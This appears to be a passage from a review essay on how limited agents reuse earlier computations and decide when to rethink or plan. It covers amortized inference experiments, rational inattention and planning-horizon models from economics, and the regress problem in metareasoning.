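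Working out which places lie on the most shortest paths takes a lot of computation, but a learner can gradually learn to prefer these places. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to produce shortest paths on the same 30 networks of places. When several paths were equally short, the trained models tended to choose the one through places that people favour as subgoals. Early in training, this preference was much stronger and led the models to put these places on paths where they didn't belong. The models had amortized the choice of subgoal into their weights, but they stored it as a tendency to produce certain routes, with no separate value for a subgoal.

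The nearest evidence for a stored subgoal value comes from brain scans. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* reports that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, increases with prediction errors about subgoals. A prediction error requires an expectation, so the brain apparently keeps track of how well progress towards a subgoal is going. But it could derive that expectation from the final goal on each new task. A devaluation test could help show whether the value is stored. The experimenter would train people on tasks where reaching a subgoal helps, tell them that the goal has changed so that the subgoal no longer helps, and see whether they still go out of their way to reach it.

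## Finding the errors that reused computations introduce

Agents also reuse earlier work when they judge how likely something is, such as whether a road is closed. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) call this amortized inference in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*. An agent can do it by reusing the answer to one question as part of the answer to another, or by training a network to answer any question of a certain type directly.

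Reuse can introduce errors in two ways. If the earlier answer was wrong, every answer built on it inherits the mistake. And if an agent gives the same answer to questions that need different answers, it will be wrong on some of them, however carefully it computed that answer.

### Building on an earlier answer

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, looked for reused computations in a task about military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general defected with probability 0.5. Every other officer defected with probability 0.7 if their superior defected and 0.3 if their superior stayed loyal. The 146 participants learned whether some officers had defected, then judged whether another officer had.

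The answer to one question could supply part of the answer to another. Suppose two junior officers with the same superior have both defected. The probability that their superior has defected is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. Now suppose another officer of the superior's rank has also defected, and the question is whether the general has. Someone who reuses the 0.84 will get 0.80, while someone who wrongly estimated the superior's probability as 0.60 and reuses that will get 0.73.

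Gershman and Goodman used each person's answer about the superior to predict their answer about the general. Among the 73 people who had answered about the superior first, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.28. Among the 73 who answered about the superior afterwards, the correlation was −0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. A control question with the same structure, but no part that participants had already worked out, showed no correlation in either group. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's answers.

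Reuse should also save time. In a second experiment, participants had to answer quickly. Compared with their speed on the control question, they answered the question about the general faster if they had already answered the one about the superior.

### How a mistake spreads

In *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments to test whether people carry a mistake from one question to the next. Dasgupta (2019) describes them in detail in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*. In the first, 84 people imagined that a friend had seen a photograph and mentioned one object in it, such as a table. They then had 20 seconds to judge the probability that the photograph also contained an object whose name begins with C.

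Some people saw a question with typical examples (a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object beginning with C). Others saw it with unlikely examples (a cannon, a cow, a canoe or any other object beginning with C) or no examples. The three versions were equivalent, but across all the objects the average answer was 59% with typical examples, 31% with unlikely ones and 50% with none.

Dasgupta and colleagues explain the differences by supposing that people imagine one object after another and note how often the object's name begins with C. Someone who starts with a chair, which often goes with a table, tends to stay with it. Someone who starts with a canoe soon moves on to a more likely object, such as a toothbrush, whose name doesn't begin with C. The starting point would stop mattering if people imagined enough objects.

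Participants then judged the probability of an object beginning with C or R, this time without examples. The average answer was 46% if the earlier question had included unlikely examples, 57% if it had included none, and 58% if it had included typical ones. The small rise after typical examples was significant only in a regression that allowed for differences between people and objects. Errors on the two questions had a correlation of 0.55 within participants, so the link was not simply due to some people always guessing high.

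People might instead have given a high second answer because they had just given a high number. To test this, the second experiment asked 80 people pairs of questions, some that shared a letter and some that did not, such as C followed by T or R. The correlation between errors was 0.41 when the questions shared a letter and 0.15 when they didn't, which suggests that people reused the answer and not just the number.

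The second experiment also tested whether people remember the objects they imagined or only the resulting estimate for C, to which they could add a new estimate for R. Dasgupta and colleagues had people memorise three digits before one of the two questions, so that they would imagine fewer objects while answering it. If people remember the objects, a mistake should carry over more strongly when the digits come before the second question, because people then add fewer new objects to the biased old ones. If they remember only the estimate, the mistake should carry over more strongly when the digits come before the first question, because that estimate is then more biased.

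The effect on the second answer was larger when people memorised digits before the first question (0.80 standard deviations) than when they did so before the second (0.56). This supports the idea that people reused a stored estimate, but chance could explain the difference. People who memorised digits before the second question remembered them better when the two questions shared a letter, which is clearer evidence that reuse saves effort.

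The third experiment, with 100 people, changed the object the friend mentioned. After a question about a photograph with a chair, for example, the next photograph contained either a book, which appears in similar scenes, or a road, which does not. The influence of typical examples carried over to similar scenes but not detectably to different ones. That difference was only marginally significant, and the influence of unlikely examples did not carry over. This is weak evidence that people limit reuse to similar questions.

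### One answer for two questions

Suppose an agent has to give the same answer to two questions because it can't tell them apart or has no room to store two answers. One question makes up 90% of cases and has a true answer of 0.8. The other makes up 10% and has a true answer of 0.3. The shared answer with the smallest average squared error is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, which is wrong by 0.05 on the common question and by 0.45 on the rare one.

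| Share of cases with the common question | Best shared answer | Error on the common question | Error on the rare question | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 |
| 99% | 0.795 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.0025 |

As the rare question becomes rarer, the agent's average score improves while its answer to that question gets worse. A test that draws questions in the same proportions as the agent's past experience therefore makes the agent look accurate. An observer has to ask the rare question often to find the error. The same applies to a cached value for a subgoal that usually helps, such as the robot's key.

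*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to explain two well-known mistakes in human judgement. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a hypothesis is true equal its prior odds, which come from how common such cases are, multiplied by how strongly the evidence favours it. People sometimes give too little weight to the prior (base-rate neglect) and sometimes too little to the evidence (conservatism).

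A study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found base-rate neglect. Participants read a description of Jack, who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer. One group had learned that he came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The first group's average answer was 0.50, and the second's was 0.55. If 0.50 was right for the set with 30 engineers, Bayes' rule gives 0.84 for the set with 70.

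Conservatism appeared in experiments with bags of poker chips. Participants knew the proportions of red and blue chips in two kinds of bag, saw some chips from one bag, and judged which kind it was. They usually revised their judgments less than Bayes' rule requires.

Dasgupta and colleagues propose that the brain has learned a mapping from questions to probabilities. The mapping has limited capacity, so it becomes most accurate on the questions the brain encounters most often. If a small network is trained mostly on questions where the priors vary widely and the evidence is weak, it can reduce its average error by following the prior and largely ignoring the evidence. Given a question with even prior odds and evidence that favours one hypothesis nine to one, the network will then output a probability close to 0.5, although the right answer is 0.9. A network trained mostly on questions with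 strong evidence and priors that vary little will learn to neglect the priors instead.

The theory therefore explains why people make opposite mistakes in different settings, which a fixed rule of thumb can't easily do. Dasgupta and colleagues also found in an experiment that changing the mix of questions changed whether people underweighted the prior or the evidence. This result is the most direct evidence that these errors depend on past questions.

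### Measuring and correcting a fast answer

An amortized answer can be wrong because the system may be unable to express the right one, even if reuse did no harm. In 2018 Chris Cremer, Xuechen Li and David Duvenaud separated these two sources of error in variational autoencoders, a type of neural network that infers hidden causes of data such as images. The approximation gap is the loss that remains even with the best answer the system can express. The amortization gap is the additional loss from using the network's quick answer instead of that best one. They found that the amortization gap was often the larger of the two.

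Suppose the agent in the example can only give answers in steps of 0.25. For the rare question, the best answer it can express is 0.25, which has a squared error of 0.0025. Its quick answer of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.2025, so the amortization gap is 0.2. For the common question, its quick answer of 0.75 is the best it can express, so the gap is 0. An observer can estimate the gap by letting the system work longer on a single question and measuring how much its answer improves.

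An agent can use the same method to correct itself, starting from the quick answer and refining it. *Hybrid predictive coding* models of the brain work this way, as *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* explains. A learned mapping supplies a starting belief based on the conclusions of earlier reasoning in similar conditions, and repeated small corrections then fit that belief to the present case. If the agent stops refining early, its answer stays close to the starting belief.

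Suppose each step of computation halves the remaining error. On the rare question, the answer falls from 0.75 to 0.525 and then to 0.4125. If the agent acts only when the probability is above 0.5, it needs two steps to reach the right decision. An agent that considers only the benefit of the next step will not start, because one step leaves the answer above 0.5. On the common question, further computation never changes the decision. The agent should therefore compute further only on the rare question, but it can't recognise that question from the quick answer, which is 0.75 in both cases. It needs some other sign, such as how rarely it has seen similar questions.

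Further computation doesn't always correct an error. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that writing out intermediate steps made language models use evidence more as people do, but a gap remained between models and people in how they gathered it. Wang found that models repeated themselves more in failed attempts at relational reasoning problems than in successful attempts of similar length.

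### Evidence that limited computation leaves unused

An agent may also give evidence too little weight because changing its beliefs takes computation, even if it reuses no earlier answer. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, worked out what such an agent should do. It chooses a new belief q to minimise

D(q, Bayesian answer) + λ × D(q, old belief)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ is the cost of each unit of change in belief. The two terms combine into a single divergence, which is smallest when

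new odds = prior odds × (strength of the evidence)^(1/(1 + λ))

If computation carries no penalty, λ is 0 and the update is Bayes' rule. If λ is 1, the agent takes the square root of the strength of the evidence. With even prior odds and evidence of nine to one, its new odds are three to one, so it answers 0.75 instead of the 0.9 that Bayes' rule gives. The prior keeps its full weight because the agent already holds that belief.

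Zhu and colleagues compared this rule with earlier experiments in which people revised their beliefs as they saw more chips. Pooling published results, they found an average weight of 0.47 on the evidence and 0.90 on the prior. Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1. Their reanalysis of data from four papers gave weights of 0.33 and 0.95. The low weight on evidence fits the theory. The pooled weight on the prior is close to 1 but reliably below it, which the theory does not explain.

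Underweighting the prior even slightly can have a large effect over many updates. If the prior's weight is 0.90 at each update, evidence from ten updates ago has only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original influence. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, point out that underweighting the prior should therefore make people's beliefs depend on the order of the evidence. They designed a task with urns and coloured beads to test this.

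The theory also fits the finding that people use a smaller share of the evidence when there is more of it. Stronger evidence requires a larger change in belief, so an agent with a fixed computation budget can make only a smaller share of that change. In a longer paper with the same main title, Zhu and Griffiths (2026) report that the theory's predictions agree with several models of how people approximate Bayes' rule.

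However, Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much effort computation takes. To explain why children's answers get closer to Bayes' rule as they grow older, for example, they assumed that computation takes less effort with age. Other reasons for resisting evidence could produce the same pattern. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) presents a similar model in which people's beliefs also depend on how good or bad the news is, so a person might keep an old belief because it is pleasant.

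Ignoring evidence does not always save much work. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) analyses an agent that follows only some of the causal links between events. Each of its calculations involves fewer variables, which usually saves a lot of computation, but the agent sometimes has to process a variable again because it did not keep the earlier result.

### Telling reuse from other explanations

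Many of these biases could also arise if people judge probabilities from a few imagined cases. *The Bayesian Sampler* presents a model of this kind. Dasgupta's thesis reports an experiment in which 69 people answered the questions about photographs while remembering digits. In the best-fitting model, they imagined about 110 objects, compared with about 230 for people without the extra task. Remembering digits strengthened the effect of unlikely examples but not of typical ones. So finding that errors shrink when people have more capacity to think is not enough to show reuse, because errors from small samples should shrink too.

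The type of bias isn't enough to identify the process that produced it either. *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* compared a model that draws samples with one that adjusts an approximate distribution, and both gave too much weight to early evidence. In *Bias in Belief Updating*, Lin, Zhu and Sanborn conclude that neither sampling nor simple rules of thumb fully explain conservatism and base-rate neglect, because people's answers fall between the two predictions.

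The best sign of reuse is that errors depend on the questions an agent has seen before. Researchers could give two groups different mixes of practice questions, then ask both the same new question with either a short or a long time to answer. If people rely on a learned shortcut, the two groups should make different errors, and each should do worst on the questions that were rare in its practice. The difference between the groups should shrink when people have time to work out the answer from scratch. If people only draw too few samples, or find it hard to change their beliefs, both groups should make the same errors.

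The experimenter must state every relevant probability in the new question, as in the experiments with poker chips. Otherwise the groups could give different answers because they had learned different facts about the world during practice, and both could be reasoning correctly from those facts.

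## Setting how often a decision rule is reviewed: models from economics

An agent that reuses an earlier answer also has to decide when to work it out again. Economists study this because their standard models assume that people and firms recompute their best plan as soon as any news arrives, while real prices and spending respond slowly. Many economists now suppose that the main expense of changing a price is working out what the new one should be, so a firm keeps its pricing rule until a review is worth the trouble. An older explanation was the physical expense of changing prices, but few products apart from magazines and restaurant meals are expensive to reprice in that way.

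### The best interval between reviews

*Inattentive Producers* (Reis, 2005) illustrates the idea with a baker. At each review, the baker learns everything relevant about customers and production costs, sets a plan for prices, and picks the date of the next review. The baker ignores all news until then. The plan can include changes, such as a discount before a holiday, so the price of bread can change without a review.

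Suppose each review costs K, and the loss from following an outdated plan grows by L per period. After t periods the baker is losing L × t per period. If reviews are d periods apart, the average cost per period is

K/d + L × d/2

which is smallest when

d = √(2K/L)

With K = 2 and L = 0.04, the best interval is √100 = 10 periods. The average cost is then 0.4 per period, half of it from reviews and half from outdated plans. Reviewing every 5 periods or every 20 would raise it to 0.5.

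Because the best interval is proportional to the square root of K, even a very easy review is worth putting off for a while. If K falls from 2 to 0.02, the best interval falls only from 10 periods to 1. Reis explains that a slightly wrong price barely changes profit, so a firm loses little by not revising a recent plan.

The loss grows faster when production costs fluctuate more and when customers are more sensitive to price. For a common type of demand, Reis finds that the best interval is approximately

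d = √(4κ / (σ²θ(θ − 1)))

where κ is the cost of a review as a share of a year's profit, σ is the typical change in production costs over a year, and θ is the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. Suppose κ is 0.001 and σ is 0.05. If θ is 5, the firm should review about every three and a half months. If θ is 2, it should review about every eleven months.

Some evidence supports this. Supermarket prices, where shoppers can easily go elsewhere, change often, while legal fees and charges for vehicle inspections and safe deposit boxes rarely do. But those three rarely changed prices were among the ten least often revised in the United States, and the other seven were government fees or prices that are physically awkward to change, such as those of coin-operated machines. The number of price changes is also a poor measure of the number of reviews if a plan can include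 changes scheduled in advance. A more direct measurement comes from one large American manufacturer, which spent 1.2% of its revenue, or 20% of its net margin, on setting its price catalogue.

*Inattentive consumers* (Reis, 2006) applies the same idea to households that recompute their spending plans only occasionally. News then affects total spending gradually, because only some households review their plans at any one time.

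In both models the agent receives no news between reviews, so a sudden shock cannot bring the next review forward. An agent that kept watching could review as soon as its plan was badly wrong, and reviews would bunch together after a large shock. But watching also takes attention. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) assumes that a firm must use attention to gather the information it needs to decide when to review a price. The firm's best policy then makes the timing of reviews partly random.

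### Paying for information

The economist Christopher Sims proposed a general way to model limited attention, called rational inattention. In the version he published in 2003, an agent can choose what to learn about its situation, but can learn only a limited amount. In most later versions, it can learn any amount but loses utility in proportion. These models measure the amount as mutual information, which is the average reduction in the agent's uncertainty about its situation. Learning which of two equally likely buses is faster removes one bit of uncertainty, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question can. A hint that is right three times in four removes only 0.19 bits, and a message that would be the same whichever bus was faster removes none.

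Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how such an agent should choose between a fixed set of actions. The probability of each action is proportional to

habitual frequency × e^(payoff / information cost)

The habitual frequency is how often the agent takes the action, averaged over all the situations it might face. The payoff is what the action would yield in the present situation, which the agent knows only imperfectly. The formula therefore describes the choices that result from gathering information optimally, and the agent does not need to calculate it.

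Suppose an agent takes a default action 90% of the time, and in the current situation an alternative is better by 1. At an information cost of 1, the default has a weight of 0.9 and the alternative has a weight of 0.1 × e = 0.27, so the agent keeps the default 77% of the time. At a cost of 0.25, the alternative's weight rises to 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.5, and the agent keeps the default only 14% of the time.

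This comparison holds the habitual frequency at 90%, but Matějka and McKay show that in the full model the agent sets that frequency to get the best average result, given how often each action is better. Suppose that in 31.5% of situations the rival is better by 1, and in the rest the default is better by 1.

| Information cost | How often the agent takes the default overall | How often it keeps the default when the rival is better |
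|---|---|---|
| 1.29 or more | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 4% |

When information is easier to get, the agent therefore notices more often that the rival option is better, and it also relies less on the default to begin with. The agent never checks if the information cost is 1.29 or more.

Multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect as cutting the information cost from 1 to 0.25. But scaling the payoffs this way would make no difference to an agent that compares the gain from planning with its average reward rate.

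### Why repeated choices stick

*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2017) extended the formula to an agent that chooses repeatedly while the world changes. The agent behaves as if unusual actions carried a penalty equal to the information cost times the negative natural logarithm of how often it takes the action at that point. At an information cost of 1, the penalty is 2.3 for an action it takes 10% of the time and 0.1 for one it takes 90% of the time.

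Someone fitting a model to the agent's choices could mistake this penalty for a real cost of switching, but the two lead to different choices when conditions change. Steiner and colleagues use the example of a company that replaces the engines in its buses. If engines become more expensive, the company replaces fewer of them, and it also has less reason to check whether an engine needs replacing. Demand for engines therefore falls further than it would with a fixed switching cost.

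They also analyse an agent that guesses which of two equally likely states holds, once now and once later, and earns 1 for each correct guess. If the state has less than about a 16% chance of changing between guesses, an agent with an information cost of 1 gathers information only before the first guess and then repeats that guess. At a 10% chance of change, its first guess is right 86% of the time and its second 79% of the time. An agent with only one guess would be right 73% of the time. The agent with two guesses learns more at the start because it will use the answer twice, just as the robot in the earlier example had more reason to store the key's value when it expected to need the key often.

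An observer could mistake this agent for one that prefers the status quo, because both may keep repeating the same guess. An experimenter can tell them apart by varying how well the earlier state predicts the later one. If the two states are unrelated, this agent will switch half the time, while an agent that prefers to repeat its guess will switch less often.

Free information can make the agent choose the right action less often. An agent that expects to see the true state after each choice has less reason to pay for information that would also help with later choices. The agent is still better off overall because it spends less on information.

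*Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics* (Costain, Nakov and Rodari, 2021) adapts the theory to regular and sale prices, with parameters chosen to match data from shops. This makes the theory usable on real prices, but matching existing data is a weaker test than predicting new data.

### The same formula in psychology

Psychologists use almost the same formula in a theory called policy compression. The theory limits how much an agent's actions can depend on its situation, because a policy with more distinctions takes more memory. Suppose an agent meets four equally common situations, and action A is best in three of them and B in the fourth. Always taking A requires no information about the situation and is right 75% of the time. Always taking the best action requires 0.81 bits, so an agent with less capacity must make some mistakes.

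*An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set size effects* (2024) gives the best policy for such an agent. The policy has the form of Matějka and McKay's formula, with the expected reward Q(s, a) as the payoff. An agent with limited capacity is therefore biased towards the actions it takes most often, and in the example it would sometimes take A when B was better.

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman report this pattern in people. Across several tasks, participants favoured simpler policies than those that would have earned the most reward, and their choices were biased towards the actions they took most often. This bias resembles a value-free habit, but under policy compression it is part of a trade-off with reward. It should therefore shrink when mistakes lose more reward, whereas a habit that depends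 on repetition alone would not.

Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that people's choices were fitted best by a mental cost that grows with the square of the information in a policy. Doubling the information quadruples the cost, and each extra bit costs more than the last. Matějka and McKay's formula still works within a single task if its information cost is set to the cost of the last unit. But a cost measured in an easy task can't be applied unchanged to a hard one.

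### Reusing past reasoning

The agents in the models so far lack facts about their situation. Ilut and Valchev (2023), in *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, model people who know all the relevant facts, such as their income and savings, but haven't worked out how much to spend. Thinking gives a person an imperfect answer, which they remember along with the situation it was for. When a similar situation comes up, they use the remembered answers to estimate the best action. The estimate is more certain the closer the new situation is to the old ones.

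The person thinks again only if the variance of that estimate is above a threshold κ, which is higher when thinking takes more effort. They then think until the variance has fallen to κ, and give the new answer a weight of

1 − κ / variance of the remembered estimate

If κ is 0.2, the person acts on memory alone in familiar situations where memory leaves a variance of 0.2 or less. At a variance of 0.4, the new answer gets half the weight, and at a variance of 1 it gets 80%. The person already knows how certain the remembered estimate is, so deciding whether to think requires no further reasoning.

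The variance measures how sure people are, which can differ greatly from how accurate they are. Ilut and Valchev show that this can produce what they call a learning trap. Suppose a household believes it should spend a lot even when its savings are low. It spends its savings and stays poor, so its situation remains familiar and it never reconsiders. The model may also explain why people whose unemployment benefits are about to run out often fail to save. They know their income will drop, but their situation is still familiar, so they keep spending as before.

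Reis's baker reviews on a date set in advance, while Ilut and Valchev's household reviews when its situation looks unfamiliar. Ilut and Valchev cite many field studies in which habits changed after circumstances did. For example, people reconsider how they travel after moving house. Firms that adopt a new technology think hard about how to use it, then settle into a routine that they rethink only after a disruption such as a machine breakdown.

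The studies fit the model, but moving house can also change which way of travelling is best, so even people who reviewed their choices every day would change their behaviour after a move. A stronger test would make the surroundings unfamiliar without changing the best option, and measure whether people take longer to decide.

### Planning a few periods and valuing the rest

Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, based a model of the economy on programs that play chess and Go. Each household plans its spending a fixed number of periods ahead, then uses a learned value for the wealth it would have left at that point, much like the plan-until-habit strategy in psychology. The learned value depends on the household's wealth but leaves out most of what the household knows about its current circumstances. Woodford points out that planning several steps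 ahead is useful only because the learned value is this coarse. A household with an accurate value for every detailed situation could look one step ahead and choose the best action.

When a central bank promises to keep interest rates low for years, the effect on spending and inflation in standard models grows without limit as the bank extends the promise, which few economists find believable. In Woodford's model, extending the promise beyond the households' planning horizon has no further effect at first, because households use past experience to value anything after that horizon.

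That value changes slowly. After each plan, the household updates it:

new stored value = γ × value found by planning + (1 − γ) × old stored value

where γ is the learning rate. But the value found by planning itself depends on the old stored value, which the household uses at the end of the plan. For illustration, suppose a certain amount of wealth has been giving a household a benefit of 1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 10. The benefit then falls permanently to 0.6, so the true value is now 6.

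| Periods the plan covers | Value found by the first new plan | Stored value after one update (γ = 0.2) | Periods until half the error is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 9.92 | about 34 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 9.72 | about 10 |

So a household that plans further ahead relies less on an outdated value and also corrects it sooner.

In *Short-term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence*, Gust, Herbst and López-Salido (2020) tested Woodford's model on US data for output growth, inflation and interest rates from 1966 to 2007. They estimated that about 50% of households and firms plan only for the current quarter, about 25% plan for two quarters, and few plan more than two years ahead. Under these estimates, an interest rate change expected a year from now directly affects spending about a sixteenth as much as the same change today.

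The model fitted the data better than versions in which everyone plans over an unlimited future. Its slowly changing values also helped explain the long rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s. Its estimate of trend inflation moved much like professional forecasters' long-term expectations, which is independent evidence for the model.

The estimated shares of planners are less certain than they look, because the model assumes that the number of planners shrinks by the same proportion with each extra quarter in the planning horizon. A single estimated number therefore determines every share. A simpler version, in which everyone had a one-period horizon, fitted slightly better. Short horizons fit the data better than long ones, but the data don't show how horizons vary between people. They are national totals and include no direct observations of households making plans.

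### Stored rules and stored values

Most of these agents could fail a devaluation test without having a cached value. If customers stopped wanting bread the day after a review, Reis's baker would keep to the old price plan until the next review. That plan is a stored rule for what to do and includes no estimate of its own value. Ilut and Valchev's household also remembers a rule, for how much to spend in different situations. An agent with limited information may keep taking its default because it hasn't found out that the default has become worse. Rational inattention and policy compression both take payoffs as given, and those payoffs could come from either a cache or a plan. Slow adjustment to news is therefore evidence that agents reuse rules or limit the information they use, but weak evidence that they cache values.

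The household in Woodford's model caches the value of its wealth, which is a means to what it will buy. The household can't plan far enough ahead to work out that value, so it uses a learned one. Of these models, this one comes closest to the alignment argument about resources. However, Woodford assumes both the planning horizon and the learned value at the end of it, rather than deriving them from limits on computation. The model shows how an agent would behave if it stored the value of wealth, but not that limited computation would make doing so its best choice.

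## Deciding when to plan without planning that decision too

Woodford's model fixes how far ahead households plan, so they never have to decide this themselves. An agent that does decide has to work out whether planning is worth the time, and working that out also takes time. It could first check whether working it out is worthwhile, but that check is another computation, which might need its own check. This is known as the regress problem.

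In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk (1996) calls the original decision P. Deciding how much effort to spend on P is a second problem, F(P), deciding how much to spend on F(P) is a third, F(F(P)), and so on. Economists often assume that an agent solves F(P) perfectly, which William Baumol and Richard Quandt called "optimal imperfection" in 1964. But F(P) is often more complicated than P, so it is odd to assume that an agent who can't solve P can solve F(P). An agent might learn the right amount of effort by trial and error, but Conlisk points out that this works only if the right amount stays the same from one problem to the next. For practical reasons, he still advises economists to stop at F(P).

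### What Lipman's theorem establishes

*How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (Lipman, 1991) describes an agent that can take $100 or a prize that depends on a 500-digit number. The prize is $0 if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. If the agent thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, finding out before choosing is worth $50 on average. But the agent may not know how long the calculation takes or whether its calculator can do it. It could buy a book of algorithms, but it may not know whether the book would help.

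Lipman builds a list of the agent's options in stages, starting with the actions. Each later stage adds every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about what the previous stage added. Lipman proved that, if this goes on long enough, the list stops growing and contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about anything on it. The proof assumes a limit on how much one computation can reveal, though the limit can be very large.

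"Long enough" usually means continuing beyond all the finite stages, because a procedure might run a computation from the first stage, then one from the second, and so on. No finite stage contains such a procedure. Lipman uses standard mathematical methods for continuing a sequence past infinity to reach the complete list.

Once the list of options is complete, an economist can assume that the agent picks the one that looks best to it, without asking how it chose its way of choosing. So an economist can model a limited agent as picking the best-looking decision procedure without contradiction.

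But an agent can't use the theorem to decide when to stop thinking, because the stages are steps in the economist's construction that the agent never goes through. The proof also doesn't show how to build the complete list for a real problem. It takes the agent's view of its options as given, and that view may be badly wrong. Lipman adds that no procedure on the list can settle the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure.

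### How hard it is to decide optimally

In computer science, the regress follows from Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of a computation. The exact value of one search step depends on all the steps the agent might run afterwards, so calculating that value is also a planning problem.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) analysed agents whose surroundings change while they plan, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment, the rover can follow its current plan or spend the time improving it. The best choice depends on where the rover is and how far its planning has progressed. If there are 100 possible locations and the planner takes 1,000 steps to finish, the problem of deciding when to plan can have 100,000 states.

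Lin proved that this problem is at most polynomially harder than the original one, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the time planning takes. Computer scientists consider that a mild increase, but exact metareasoning is still impractical because deciding when to plan takes longer than planning, and the method in the proof has to run the planner to the end before it can set up the metareasoning problem.

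Other versions are even harder. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a newspaper company that has a few hours each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, its best plan is to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units of money. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan because work on the third city saves money only after several hours.

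They proved that dividing up the time is NP-complete, even when the company knows exactly what each hour will achieve. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. The problem becomes easy if each hour achieves less than the one before, but many algorithms start with a setup phase that achieves nothing.

Choosing which options to examine is at least as hard. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot has time for two tests before it digs for gold, silver or copper. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, only gold could be better, so it tests for gold next; otherwise it tests for copper. They proved that finding the best first test is NP-hard in general, even when each option has at most one test.

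These results concern the hardest cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they are not an argument against metareasoning. But they rule out a general method that is always both fast and optimal, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) describes planners that work with unknown deadlines. Even a simplified version with known deadlines takes too long to solve exactly, so these planners use a simpler rule to allocate computing time in fixed chunks.

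### Ways to stop the regress

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) argues that metareasoning can't fully describe a limited agent, because each new level of reasoning uses more resources. But the higher levels matter little if the first check is quick. Suppose planning takes ten seconds and checking whether to plan takes a hundredth of a second. Deciding whether to skip the check could save at most a hundredth of a second. A more accurate check might save more, but the agent or its designer can look for one in advance and use it for many decisions.

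The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as the uncertainty threshold in Pezzulo and colleagues' model. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), which calls the regress "Hamlet's problem", stops it by accepting that the highest level of reasoning may not be optimal. Philosophers have debated whether stopping there is rational. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls one common response "the way of weakening" because it requires less of a rational agent. Either way, a fixed rule is limited in practice because it doesn't adjust when the stakes or the time needed for planning change.

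A formula such as Keramati and colleagues' rule can take these into account. Russell and Wefald's formula and Lin's formula both assume that the agent will stop thinking after the next step, but Lin's method repeats the calculation at every step, so the agent can still go on thinking. All these formulas gain speed by leaving something out, such as the value of later steps or the chance that planning will give a wrong answer.

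Before the agent starts, a designer can also choose its rule for when to plan. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, points out that a machine with limited speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them, or a small group of equally good ones, must do best in the environments the designer has in mind. That program may contain a rule for when to plan, which the machine can follow without evaluating it. Evolution could have given animals such rules in a similar way. However, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of 1,000 bits, so a designer can't try them all. A program that does best on average may also do badly in a rare situation.

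### Learning when planning pays

An agent can also learn from experience when planning is worthwhile. It describes each situation by a few features that are easy to compute, and predicts

gain from planning = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The agent plans if the predicted gain outweighs the time and computation that planning takes. Callaway and colleagues' learned mixture follows this rule and includes the myopic value as one of its features.

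Instead of finding the weights on practice problems, as that method does, an agent can correct them after each plan:

new weight = old weight + α × (actual gain − predicted gain) × feature

where α is the learning rate. Suppose feature 1 is the uncertainty of the cached values and feature 2 is the difference between the best two. The weights are 0.4 and −0.3, so the agent expects to gain more from planning when it is uncertain and less when one option is clearly ahead. With an uncertainty of 2 and a difference of 1, the predicted gain is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If planning costs 0.35, the agent plans.

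Suppose the plan turns out only 0.1 better than the action the agent would have taken without planning. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change to 0.32 and −0.34. The next time the agent is in the same situation, it predicts a gain of 0.30 and acts without planning. The prediction takes only two multiplications and an addition, so the agent can make it every time without first deciding whether to.

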